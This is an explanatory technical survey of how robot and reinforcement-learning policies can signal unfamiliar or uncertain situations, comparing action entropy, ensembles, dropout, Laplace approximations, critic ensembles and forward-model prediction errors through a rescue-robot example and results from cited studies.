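Agents can make confident errors in a variant of the same game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end ran competently past it when it was elsewhere, because they had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent's action probabilities would indicate uncertainty. They tried five scores, including entropy and the top probability, on 1,000 levels. When a score crossed its threshold, an expert policy chose the next action.

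Help improved the results whichever score the agent used, and the five scores performed about equally well. But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked mostly at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking just as often but at random moments worked better, probably because some of the help came early enough.

The researchers then trained two programs on the test levels themselves to learn when best to ask for help. The program that received the raw image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program that received only the policy's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin visible and 13.4 percent without it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy's features probably do not represent the coin. They never needed to, because going right was always enough during training. If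 the features do not represent the coin, no score computed from the action probabilities could react to a misplaced one, whatever the formula or threshold. The search robots in *AdverSAR* that drove straight to the old target positions may have made the same kind of mistake, and their entropy could well have been low throughout.

Newer tests mostly confirm that these scores are weak, though not useless. Deng and colleagues trained policies in a grid world of four rooms and then changed the task. In one version the goal could appear in a different room, and in another the agent needed a key to get through a locked door. Neither entropy nor the top probability usefully separated familiar from unfamiliar states. An "energy" score did better by keeping the overall level of the raw numbers, which softmax discards. The score is the logarithm of $\sum_j e^{z_j}$, with a minus sign in some definitions.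 Without the minus sign, it equals 2.4 for raw numbers of 2, 1, 0 and −1 but 12.4 for 12, 11, 10 and 9. Training tends to raise it in states that the policy visits often, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar state. However, it isn't guaranteed to be low in every unfamiliar state, and the clearest separation came from policies that had also trained on examples of unfamiliar states.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for a weaker agent to decide when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid worlds, video games and a simulated robot arm. The scores tested included entropy, the top probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and energy. No method of any kind was the best in more than three environments, and handing over at random was again surprisingly competitive. But scores based on the policy's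 output clearly beat Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual inputs, in 10 of the 19. Programs trained with access to the test conditions did better in 15 of the 19 when their inputs included the raw observation, which fits the finding about the missing coin.

For robots, predicting failure is more useful than detecting novelty. *SAFE* (2025) tested failure detectors on large robot models that follow written instructions. Two of the models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, produce actions as sequences of tokens, and each token has its own probability distribution. AUROC measured how reliably failed attempts scored higher than successful ones on tasks held back from the detectors' training. For token scores, it was between 0.50 and 0.54 on OpenVLA and between 0.58 and 0.69 on π0-FAST. Averaged over the two models, AUROC was 0.54 to 0.62 for token scores, about 0.70 for the spread of ten sampled actions, and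 0.77 to 0.78 for detectors trained on the models' internal features. Those trained detectors had the advantage of learning from labeled successes and failures. Comparing token scores with sampled actions is more instructive, because both use only the policy's output. In OpenVLA, neighboring tokens stand for nearly the same movement, so an even split between two of them may reflect little real uncertainty about how to move.

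The best recent evidence for action uncertainty comes from *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026). The policy starts with random noise and moves it step by step toward a sequence of actions. The uncertainty score measures how strongly nearby starting points spread apart during this process, and in the later steps it agrees fairly well with entropy estimated from sampled actions. The researchers moved objects progressively further from their usual places in ten simulated tasks. Success fell from 99.6 percent to 54.7, 34.0 and 10.2 percent, and the score rose at each stage. This is encouraging for changes that the policy's features capture, such as the position of an object it has to grasp. But the result covers only one type of change, and an average score that rises with the size of the change does not show how often a single reading would trigger a false alarm.

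### Speeds and steering angles

Instead of choosing one of four moves, a tracked robot may set a forward speed and a turning rate. The policy then usually gives a mean $\mu_i$ for each command, and the robot draws the actual value from a Gaussian (bell curve) around it with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The entropy is

$$H = \sum_i \left(\log \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e)\right)$$

With illustrative standard deviations of 0.1 meters per second for speed and 0.2 radians per second for turning, the entropy is −1.07 nats. Negative values are normal for continuous actions. Expressing the speed in centimeters per second would add 4.6 nats even though the robot's behavior is the same, so a threshold is valid only for the units it was set in. Gaussian entropy also has no upper limit, so it can't be normalized by dividing by a maximum.

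The means do not appear in the formula. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, studied widely used PPO implementations in which the spreads do not depend on the observation either. Training adjusts each $\sigma_i$, but its value is then the same for every input. For a clear observation $o$ and a smoky one $o'$, the difference is

$$H(o') - H(o) = \sum_i (\log \sigma_i - \log \sigma_i) = 0$$

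If the spread of the controller's action distribution doesn't depend on the observation, smoke can change the mean actions and make the robot swerve wildly without changing the entropy. Familiar and unfamiliar cases always have the same entropy, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any shift. Engineers can check for this without running a test by seeing whether the code computes the spread from the observation.

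Measuring entropy after the commands pass through a limiter does not solve the problem. Many controllers keep commands within the motors' range with the tanh function, which squeezes together values near the limits. The entropy of the squeezed commands therefore depends on the mean, but with a fixed spread it would mostly track the robot's speed, falling near full speed and rising at moderate speeds.

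A spread that depends on the observation can change when conditions do, but it may narrow when it should widen. Deng and colleagues trained policies with such spreads for a simulated robot arm, using a separate spread for each of four commands and a lower limit of 0.5 on each. When the arm faced a task it had not trained on, the spreads clustered at that limit. They were wider on familiar tasks, because training had widened them where many different movements worked. An alarm for high entropy would therefore have gone off on the familiar task but not on the unfamiliar one. The experiment covered only two pairs of tasks, with three training runs each, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that unfamiliar conditions always widen the spread.

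Engineers can instead build a network whose spread grows in unfamiliar states. Palenicek and colleagues put a layer of fixed random periodic functions before the output and treat the final weights as Gaussian random variables. Training on demonstrations narrows the weights only in directions that the demonstrations cover. Observations unlike the demonstrations point in other directions, so the spread returns to its wide starting value and, after tanh, covers the available range almost evenly. They wanted a learning robot to explore new states rather than repeat unsuitable actions, but an entropy alarm needs the same property. However, the random layer works on features from an ordinary network, so if those features are the same with and without smoke, the spread will be too.

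### Policies without entropy, and harmless entropy

Some policies output only one action. Entropy can't be used to monitor their uncertainty, because it is zero for every observation if the actions are discrete, and the Gaussian formula gives minus infinity if they are continuous. If a policy computes probabilities but the robot always takes the most probable action, the robot can still record the probabilities.

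A deep Q-network estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. An engineer could feed those values into softmax, but the resulting entropy would depend on an arbitrary scale. Values of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 give over 99 percent of maximum entropy as they are, and 33 percent if divided by 0.05 first. This may be one reason recent benchmarks rely on other signals. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a deep Q-network, and none of them used action probabilities. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same researchers, compared fifteen detectors, and the families it lists do not include policy entropy either. As a result, there is little direct evidence on how entropy compares with the best current detectors.

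Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, such as when two routes around a rubble pile are equally good. If robot A's policy gives each of those two moves a probability of 0.49, entropy is 57 percent of the maximum. If smoke later causes the policy to wrongly give one move a probability of 0.94, entropy is only 21 percent of the maximum. Any threshold low enough to catch the error in smoke would also trigger a false alarm at the rubble pile. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out that the variance of continuous actions has the same weakness, because valid actions can be far apart. Distinguishing a harmless tie from a lack of knowledge requires more than one model.

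### The effect of an entropy bonus

Designers often reward entropy during training so that a policy keeps exploring. They add a bonus of $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $\alpha$ sets its weight. For a single decision, the best policy is then

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of move $a$. Suppose north is worth one point more than each of the other three moves. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the best policy gives north a probability of 0.95 and has 19 percent of maximum entropy. With $\alpha = 0.5$, north gets 0.71 and entropy is 66 percent. Both policies value the moves identically and prefer the same one, yet their entropies differ by more than a factor of three.

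Small changes in the bonus's weight can have large effects. In a toy problem in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.15 spread the policy over the whole range of actions early in training, and the bonus then kept it wide. For Gaussian policies, He and colleagues show that the usual bonus pushes the logarithm of every spread upward with constant force, however wide the spread is. Their simulated walker's spreads ended up much wider with this bonus than without one.

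A larger bonus can also make the controller worse. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which an algorithm that counts future entropy as part of its reward settled on the wrong action, while PPO found the right one. A bonus also does not fix the weakness in unfamiliar conditions, because training applies it only to observations that the simulator generates. It raises entropy in clear air but does not control entropy in smoke, so the difference between them may even shrink. Engineers therefore have to measure normal entropy again whenever they retrain a policy with different settings. If they trained robots A and B with different bonuses, 0.9 nats could be normal for A and alarming for B.

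## Compare several models to find what the controller has not learned

Comparing several separately trained policies can help distinguish a harmless tie between two moves from a lack of knowledge. If they all split probability evenly between the moves, the moves are probably about equally good. If each policy assigns high probability to a different move, training did not establish which move is better, and more relevant data might.

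### How an ensemble works

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same job. For robot A, they could build and use one in five steps:

1. Create four copies of the policy network and give each different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately. In a simulator, each can generate its own missions. If the copies learn from a fixed set of recorded examples, each gets its own random sample, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the original set contains about 63 percent of the distinct examples, some of them more than once.
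3. During the mission, feed the same observation to all four networks every second.
4. Average the four sets of action probabilities and calculate how far the individual sets differ from the average.
5. Let one network choose the moves and use the other three only for the score. If the robot drew its moves from the average instead, it could hesitate between two good routes and follow neither.

Statisticians call the sampling in step 2 bootstrapping. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for reinforcement learning in which random masks hide different experiences from each network.

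Training pushes the networks toward similar outputs on observations in the training data. But many different sets of weights fit those observations about equally well, and they can produce very different outputs on other observations. Each network's random initial weights and random sample of the training data determine which set it ends up with, so the networks tend to disagree on unfamiliar observations.

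To measure the disagreement among $M$ models, let $\pi_m$ be the probabilities from model $m$ and $\bar\pi$ their average. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(\pi_m) + I, \qquad I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_a \pi_m(a)\log\frac{\pi_m(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

The average of the models' entropies estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information $I$ estimates epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much you would learn about the action by finding out which model produced it. It is zero when all models give the same probabilities.

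Suppose all four models give the moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The average is the same, so the total entropy is 0.69 nats. Each model's entropy is also 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. Now suppose two models give the first move a probability of 1 and the other two give the second move a probability of 1. The average and total entropy are unchanged, but each model has an entropy of zero, so the whole 0.69 is disagreement. Real cases usually fall in between. If two models give 0.8 and 0.2 to the first two moves and the other two give 0.2 and 0.8, the total is still 0.69, of which 0.50 is the models' average entropy and 0.19 is disagreement.

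This method can overestimate epistemic uncertainty when the models are policies. Suppose two of them learned to pass a rubble pile on the left and two on the right, and both routes are equally good. Chance during training decided which side each policy prefers, but the formula counts the difference as epistemic uncertainty, although the robot lacks no useful knowledge. Engineers can avoid this by training the ensemble on a question with one right answer, such as whether the robot will hit something. They could also train several small networks to imitate the deployed policy's probabilities on its training observations, so that all the networks have the same target.

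### Predicting collisions

In an early experiment of this kind, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal while avoiding one moving obstacle. The researchers wanted to know where a collision was uncertain, and they argued that the uncertainty of a policy's output would mix several objectives together. They therefore trained five networks to predict the probability of a collision for each of 11 headings. At every step, each network ran 20 times with a random 30 percent of its units switched off, a technique called dropout. The resulting 100 samples took 32 milliseconds on average.

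The vehicle then chose the heading with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost} = 200\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + 25\,\mathrm{E}(P) + 2\,t$$

Here $\mathrm{E}(P)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ are the mean and variance of the predicted collision probabilities, and $t$ is the estimated time to the goal. In an illustrative case, two headings have equal times. The first has a mean collision probability of 0.10 and no variance, so its collision terms add up to 2.5. The second has a mean of 0.05 but a variance of 0.04, so its collision terms add up to 9.25. The vehicle takes the first heading because the networks all predict the same risk for it. Early in training, the weight on variance was negative, which sent the vehicle toward uncertain headings so that it could learn about them.

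During training, the obstacle cooperated in avoiding collisions and the vehicle observed it without error. Lütjens and colleagues then degraded the observations in the main tests. They compared the vehicle with a version that trained in the same way but ignored variance.

| Test condition | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with the version that ignored variance |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | About the same |
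| Noise on the obstacle's position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Obstacle's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | About the same |
| Obstacle's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty figures are variances summed over the headings. The variance of a probability cannot exceed about 0.25, so the sum for 11 headings cannot exceed about 2.75. Hiding the obstacle's position brought the networks close to complete disagreement. But a larger rise in uncertainty did not mean a larger benefit. Missing observations raised uncertainty more than noise did, yet the cautious vehicle had no fewer collisions than the other version, whose only disadvantage was that it took longer to reach the goal.

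In another test, the obstacle no longer cooperated in avoiding the vehicle, but uncertainty did not rise significantly. The researchers offer two explanations. Cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away, so an uncooperative one's motion may not have been new to the networks. Alternatively, dropout may have made the networks overconfident. In a rescue team, a faulty teammate that no longer gives way could similarly look normal until it is too close.

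### Cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble of four policies needs four training runs, so engineers often approximate it with a single network.

Dropout at run time is the simplest substitute for an ensemble. Designers normally use dropout only in training, to keep a network from relying too much on a few units. If the robot leaves it on during the mission and runs the network 20 times, it gets 20 slightly different predictions, and the decomposition above applies to them too. The theoretical justification is that the predictions approximate Bayesian inference, which would consider every plausible setting of the network's weights in proportion to how well it fits the data.

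The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the designers choose. Consider a single connection with weight $w$ and input $x$ that stays on with probability $p$, and whose output the software divides by $p$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the output is

$$w^2x^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $w = x = 1$ and $p = 0.7$, this is 0.43, whether the network learned that weight from a hundred examples or a million. In a full network, training can reduce the spread on familiar inputs, but nothing guarantees a large spread on unfamiliar ones. Dropout also has to be part of training, because switching off units in a network trained without it can damage the output.

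The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network and asks how far its weights could move before it fitted the training data noticeably worse. Where the training loss rises steeply, the data determine the weight closely. Where the loss is almost flat, many values would do. The method describes this with a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights, whose covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the loss's curvature. To save computing, engineers often apply it only to the last layer. If $\phi(o)$ is the list of features that enters this layer, the variance of a move's raw number is

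$$\mathrm{Var}(z_a) = \phi(o)^\top\, \Sigma_a\, \phi(o)$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of the weights for move $a$. Suppose there are two features. The training data determine the first one's weight well, with a variance of 0.01, but hardly constrain the second one's, with a variance of 1. An observation that activates only the first feature at strength 1 gives a variance of 0.01, and one that activates only the second gives a variance of 1, a hundred times as much. The robot can draw several sets of last-layer weights from the Gaussian and compute the mutual information as before, with only one pass through the rest of the network. These sets all lie close to one trained solution, however, while a full ensemble can contain very different solutions.

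The curvature also has to come from a suitable loss. In *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) argue that the approximation needs a loss that measures how probable the model makes its training data. The usual loss of a diffusion model, which generates actions by removing noise step by step, may not qualify, so they use a policy loss that weights the log probability of each action by estimated future reward. They added the approximation to improve exploration, because the spread a policy learns captures only aleatoric uncertainty and is often too narrow after a shift. The same reason applies when the approximation is used to raise alarms.

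### Ensembles of critics

Engineers can also train several critics, the networks that estimate future reward, and use the variance of their estimates as the score. Adding critics often takes much less computation than adding whole policies. Critics are also less likely to disagree just because two routes are equally good, since both routes have the same value. But a critic that takes the simulator's full state could not run on the robot, so Robot A would need critics that take only what it can sense.

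An ordinary critic predicts one number, but some critics predict several quantiles of the possible future reward. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give a formula that uses variances to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble of these critics. Suppose one critic predicts a low outcome of 2 and a high outcome of 6, and another predicts 4 and 8. The four numbers have a variance of 5. Averaging the two critics gives outcomes of 3 and 7, whose variance of 4 is the aleatoric part. The critics' low outcomes have a variance of 1, as do their high outcomes, so the epistemic part is 1.

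Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, used a critic ensemble to decide whether a policy was ready to leave the simulator. Their method, UARL, trains the critics on two sets of simulated data. On the ordinary set, each critic learns to predict future reward as usual. On the second set, for which the researchers changed a physical property such as the robot's mass, an extra loss term pushes each critic's prediction $Q_i$ away from its usual training target $y_i$:

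$$\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i - y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

This penalty is largest when the prediction matches the target and shrinks as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by $\delta$. The critics therefore learn to give similar values on ordinary data but can give different values just outside it.

The researchers tested the method on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default controller on the real robot and calculated the critics' variance on each recording. The new policy had trained with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's body. It walked stably in simulation, but the variance exceeded the threshold, so the researchers did not deploy it. They widened the range to 3 kilograms either way, retrained briefly and recalculated the variance, which was now below the updated threshold for every recording. They then widened the range of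 ground friction in the same way. On the real robot, the final policy carried a 3-kilogram load in one-minute trials on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo without failing.

Few studies test an uncertainty score on physical robots, but the successful trials do not show that the rejected policy would have failed. Widening the training range also moved the threshold, so a policy can pass partly because the threshold changed. Simulation provides better evidence that the score is useful. When Danesh and colleagues deployed policies on a simulated four-legged robot regardless of the score, those with higher critic variance earned less reward.

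Ordinary critic ensembles were less consistent. On the same simulated robot with altered mass, a method called EDAC separated familiar from unfamiliar cases well after one round of further training but rarely after two. EDAC used ten critics, while UARL used two. UARL raised memory use from about 2 to 4 gigabytes and training time by about 10 percent. However, UARL's critics had learned to disagree about altered mass, which was also what the test changed. A fairer test for unanticipated change would train the critics to disagree about altered mass and then alter something else, such as the sensor range.

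### Adding a score to a finished policy

A second full policy is particularly expensive when the first is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position and outputs movements. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) leave the finished policy unchanged and compare its internal features with those it produced on its training demonstrations. The similarity of two sets of features falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance between them grows. If $c$ lists the current observation's similarity to each stored example, and the matrix $C$ holds the similarities among the stored examples, the score is

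$$u = 1 - c^\top (C + \lambda I)^{-1} c$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one stored example, the formula reduces to $1 - c^2/(1+\lambda)$. The length scale is the distance that sets how fast similarity falls. For $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 at the example itself, 0.63 one length scale away and almost 1 three length scales away. The score depends only on how well the stored examples cover the present situation, not on what the policy does.

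Keller and colleagues tested two versions of a single-policy score on simulated household tasks, one using features near the policy's output and the other using its image and language features. Both had a higher average AUROC than the disagreement between two separately trained policies. Over 17 changes to the starting observation, the averages were 0.86 for the output features, 0.81 for the image and language features and 0.80 for the disagreement between policies. For changes in the middle of a task, they were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.76.

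Detection depended more on the type of change than on the method. All three scores detected a blacked-out wrist camera perfectly. Dimming the light to 40 percent gave AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84, and mild image noise gave only 0.58 or 0.59. A 3-centimeter error in the reported position of the robot's hand gave 0.50 to 0.62, but a separate score computed only from the robot's own position readings detected that error perfectly. Robot A could also have separate scores for its range sensor and for radio messages, which would help the operator see where to look. However, separate scores can miss unfamiliar combinations of inputs. When the researchers gave the robot a familiar instruction for objects that were not in the scene, the scores for individual inputs stayed at 0.50, while the three whole-policy scores reached 0.93 to 1.00.

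Unfamiliar inputs were not always harmful. Changes that the scores detected more easily tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But some changes that the output features detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Some changes to the scene that were harder to detect lowered it by about 40 points.

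The study also casts doubt on an established test of these scores, which checks whether average uncertainty is higher on tasks where the policy fails more often. The two-policy score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with failure, but counting each task's training demonstrations gave 0.82. A good result on this test therefore mostly shows that a score can identify which tasks the training data covered. When the researchers compared ordinary starting positions within the same task, the AUROC for predicting failure was only 0.55 for the two policies and 0.61 for the output features. These within-task results are the relevant ones for a rescue robot, which spends all day on the single task of searching. All the results come from one type of policy in simulation, and the researchers did not test whether the scores would warn of a failure in time.

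### A broader comparison

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of uncertainty methods and compares 23 of them on image classification. The study puts many methods through the same tests, although it does not test robot policies. The table shows AUROC averaged over three runs. Near cases resemble the training images, and far cases differ more from them. ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and CIFAR-10 contains small images of ten kinds.

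| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Dropout | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Full ensemble | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Evidential network (EDL) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Posterior network | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
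| Sub-ensemble | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full ensembles beat a single network, but not by much. Dropout was no better than the single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, so a team can't rely on a ranking from one dataset. The credal wrapper did better than the plain ensemble in all four columns. It keeps the range of probabilities from several networks instead of only averaging them, which takes little extra computation once the ensemble exists.

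Evidential networks are designed to give both an answer and its uncertainty in one pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer, and little total evidence is supposed to mean high epistemic uncertainty. Needing only one pass would suit a small robot, but EDL and the posterior network, a related method, both did worse than an ordinary network in every column. An evidential network has to learn how much evidence to output, and ordinary training data don't show it how much to output for inputs far from those data. Hofman and colleagues see their results as support for recent criticism of how these methods represent epistemic uncertainty.

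The study also tested how well each method identified images it was likely to misclassify. The score, which averages accuracy as the system sets aside more of its most uncertain images, was 0.927 for a single network and 0.935 for the ensemble. An ensemble may therefore help more with detecting unfamiliar inputs than with finding ordinary mistakes.

### When ensembles fail

An ensemble can fail because its members are too similar. Sub-ensembles save computing by sharing most of one network and duplicating only the layers near the output. On CIFAR-10 they classified images well, but their disagreement detected unfamiliar images no better than guessing, probably because copies that receive the same features produce similar outputs. Fully separate networks can also converge on similar solutions. To make the members differ more, engineers can vary the training data or the network design, or reward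 disagreement directly as UARL does.

More varied members do not help if they all make the same mistake. For critics with mean estimate $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a true value $Q$ under the new conditions, Danesh and colleagues show that the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (Q_i - Q)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu - Q)^2$$

The robot can calculate only the variance, $\sigma^2$. Suppose four critics value a route at 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, but fresh rubble has reduced its true value to 2. The variance is 0.005, while the squared error of the mean is 36. High variance guarantees that the critics' average error is large, but that error can also be large when variance is low. During training, comparing the critics' estimates with the observed reward can help expose an error they share, and Carrasco-Davis and colleagues include this comparison in their measure of uncertainty. A rescue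 robot receives no reward during its mission, so it cannot make the comparison.

Models trained in the same simulator are likely to share blind spots. Five game agents trained on levels where going right was always enough would probably all agree to run past the misplaced coin. Smoke could cause the same problem for robot A. If it scatters the sensor's signal and produces erratic readings, the networks may well disagree. But if it only absorbs the signal, a blocked cell three steps away could return the same "nothing detected" as an empty one. The observation would then look like a clear corridor, and no number of policies given that observation could tell the two apart.

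For simple controllers, running several policies on board is a smaller problem than training them. If one of robot A's policies takes an illustrative 2 milliseconds, four take 8 milliseconds out of each second. But four policies need four training runs, and training whole teams several times is even more demanding. For a vision-language-action model, running several policies during the mission becomes the bottleneck. Keller and colleagues needed 38.8 minutes on a graphics processor to score 500 starting situations with two policies, or about 4.7 seconds per situation. Their score from image and language features took about 0.1 seconds, and their score from output features took about 1.1 seconds. A robot that decides every second could use only the fastest of the three at every step.

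For robots A, B and C, a reasonable first choice would be four small networks per robot that imitate its deployed policy. They take little compute to train, and they do not disagree just because several routes are equally good. If the networks still agree when testers introduce smoke, adding more is unlikely to help much, and the team would need a score based on other information.

| Method | What it needs | Cost during the mission | Typical failure |
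|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of policies | Several full training runs | One pass per policy | Policies differ over equally good routes or share a blind spot |
| Networks that imitate the policy | Recorded observations and action probabilities | One pass per small network | All copy the same mistake |
| Dropout at run time | A network trained with dropout | Perhaps 20 passes through one network | Spread stays small in unfamiliar conditions |
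| Ensemble of critics | Critics that use only what the robot senses | One pass per critic | All misjudge the new situation in the same way |
| Laplace approximation of the last layer | A finished network, its training data and a suitable loss | One pass and some matrix arithmetic | Features do not change when conditions do |
| Comparison with stored features | A finished policy and its training observations | One pass or a little more, plus the comparison | Alarms at harmless novelty |
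| Evidential network | Training with a special loss | One pass | Reports strong evidence for unfamiliar inputs |

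## Check whether the world still behaves as predicted

Suppose robot A is driving north toward a wall when its tracks start to slip on wet debris, so that it barely moves. Its range sensor still works and returns ordinary distances, so the policy keeps giving north a probability of 0.94 and action entropy stays at 0.29 nats. The members of an ensemble of policies would probably agree too, because they all receive the same readings. To detect the problem, the robot's software has to compare each move's predicted effect with its actual effect.

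### A slipping robot, second by second

A forward model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the robot's action. Engineers train it on recorded runs in normal conditions. Each recording already contains the observation that came next, so nobody has to label the data. During the mission, the robot predicts the next reading at every move and calculates the error when that reading arrives. Dividing the error by its usual size makes errors from different sensors comparable.

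In a hypothetical case, each move north should bring robot A 1.5 meters closer to the wall. On dry ground, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.3 meters. The robot reaches the wet debris in second 3.

| Second | Distance before (m) | Predicted distance after (m) | Actual distance after (m) | Error in standard deviations | Average of last three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 | |
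| 2 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 | |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

All these distances also occur on normal drives, but it is unusual for a move north to take the robot only from 3.1 to 2.5 meters. With an alarm threshold of 2, the single-step error triggers an alarm in second 3 and the three-second average triggers one in second 4. The average is slower, but one bump with an error of 3.0 would not trigger its alarm.

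The forward model should not keep learning during the mission, because it would soon predict the slipping correctly and the error would fall. Check-VLA, a verifier described in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), checks planned actions against a model whose parameters stay fixed. The error appears only after the robot has moved, which is acceptable on wet debris but too late at the edge of a hole. *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) reports the same limitation for a method that relearns terrain from a robot's commands and measured motion.

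Chance complicates the prediction. If moves on loose gravel failed one time in five during training, a model that predicts a single distance would settle near the average of 1.2 meters. It would then be wrong by 0.3 meters after a normal move and by 1.2 meters after a slip. PEDM, a detector that Haider and colleagues published in 2023, uses several networks that each predict a probability distribution. Each network $m$ draws several candidate next states $\hat{s}^{(m,k)}$, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest candidate:

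$$\text{score} = \min_{m,k}\left\|s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

With enough draws, at least one candidate will usually land near a familiar slip, so the slip gets a low score. But five slips in a row would each get a low score too, even though the chance of that run on gravel is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003.

### What observations alone can show

Other detectors ignore the action and check only whether an observation resembles the training data. An autoencoder does this by measuring reconstruction error, the squared difference between the observation and the network's copy of it. Suppose robot A has two forward-facing range sensors that always agreed in training. The autoencoder can then store their average and use it to reconstruct both readings. If dust makes the sensors return 3 meters and 1 meter, the copy is 2 and 2, and the squared error is 2. However, an autoencoder can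 also accurately reconstruct inputs unlike any it trained on, and so fail to flag them. Here, it would reconstruct readings of 9 and 9 perfectly, even though the sensors never returned more than 6 in training.

Random network distillation uses two networks. Engineers give the first one random weights and never train it, so it assigns arbitrary but fixed numbers to each observation. They train the second to reproduce those numbers on the training data. In a clear corridor, the first network might output 0.70 and the second 0.69, for a squared error of 0.0001. In smoke, they might output −1.2 and 0.4, for a squared error of 2.56. Because the first network always produces the same output for the same input, randomness in the environment doesn't add to the error.

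*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, half of this squared error, averaged over $K$ outputs, has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. Two networks with three outputs each could therefore replace an ensemble of four. But the proof requires identical architectures and treats outputs that share hidden layers as independent. The sub-ensembles that detected unfamiliar images no better than guessing also shared layers, so the result may not hold for the small networks on a robot.

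A robot's sensors determine what a check on its observations can detect. *SlipSense* (2026) fed force and motion data from a legged robot to an autoencoder and detected slips better than a method based on velocities. *SlipSense* tested the autoencoder only on rigid, uniform surfaces with one gait, so it may not work on rubble. Robot A has only range readings, so it has no comparable signal.

Mittag and colleagues compared these kinds of checks on simulated control tasks. Acrobot is a two-part arm that has to swing upward, LunarLander is a spacecraft that has to land, and Breakout is a simple video game. The table shows AUROC for an autoencoder, a single forward model and PEDM.

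| Change during the run | Task | Autoencoder | Forward model | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement larger than normal | Acrobot | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Readings shuffled in time | LunarLander | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Observations delayed | LunarLander | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Observations delayed | Breakout | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Movement weaker after certain actions | Acrobot | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

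The first row is the closest to wet debris, although its movements are too large rather than too small. In that test, the autoencoder was barely better than guessing, while the forward model did well. Disagreement among several forward models had an AUROC of only 0.59. These models also predicted the next state, but the disagreement score did not compare their predictions with what happened. Making that comparison matters more here than the number of models.

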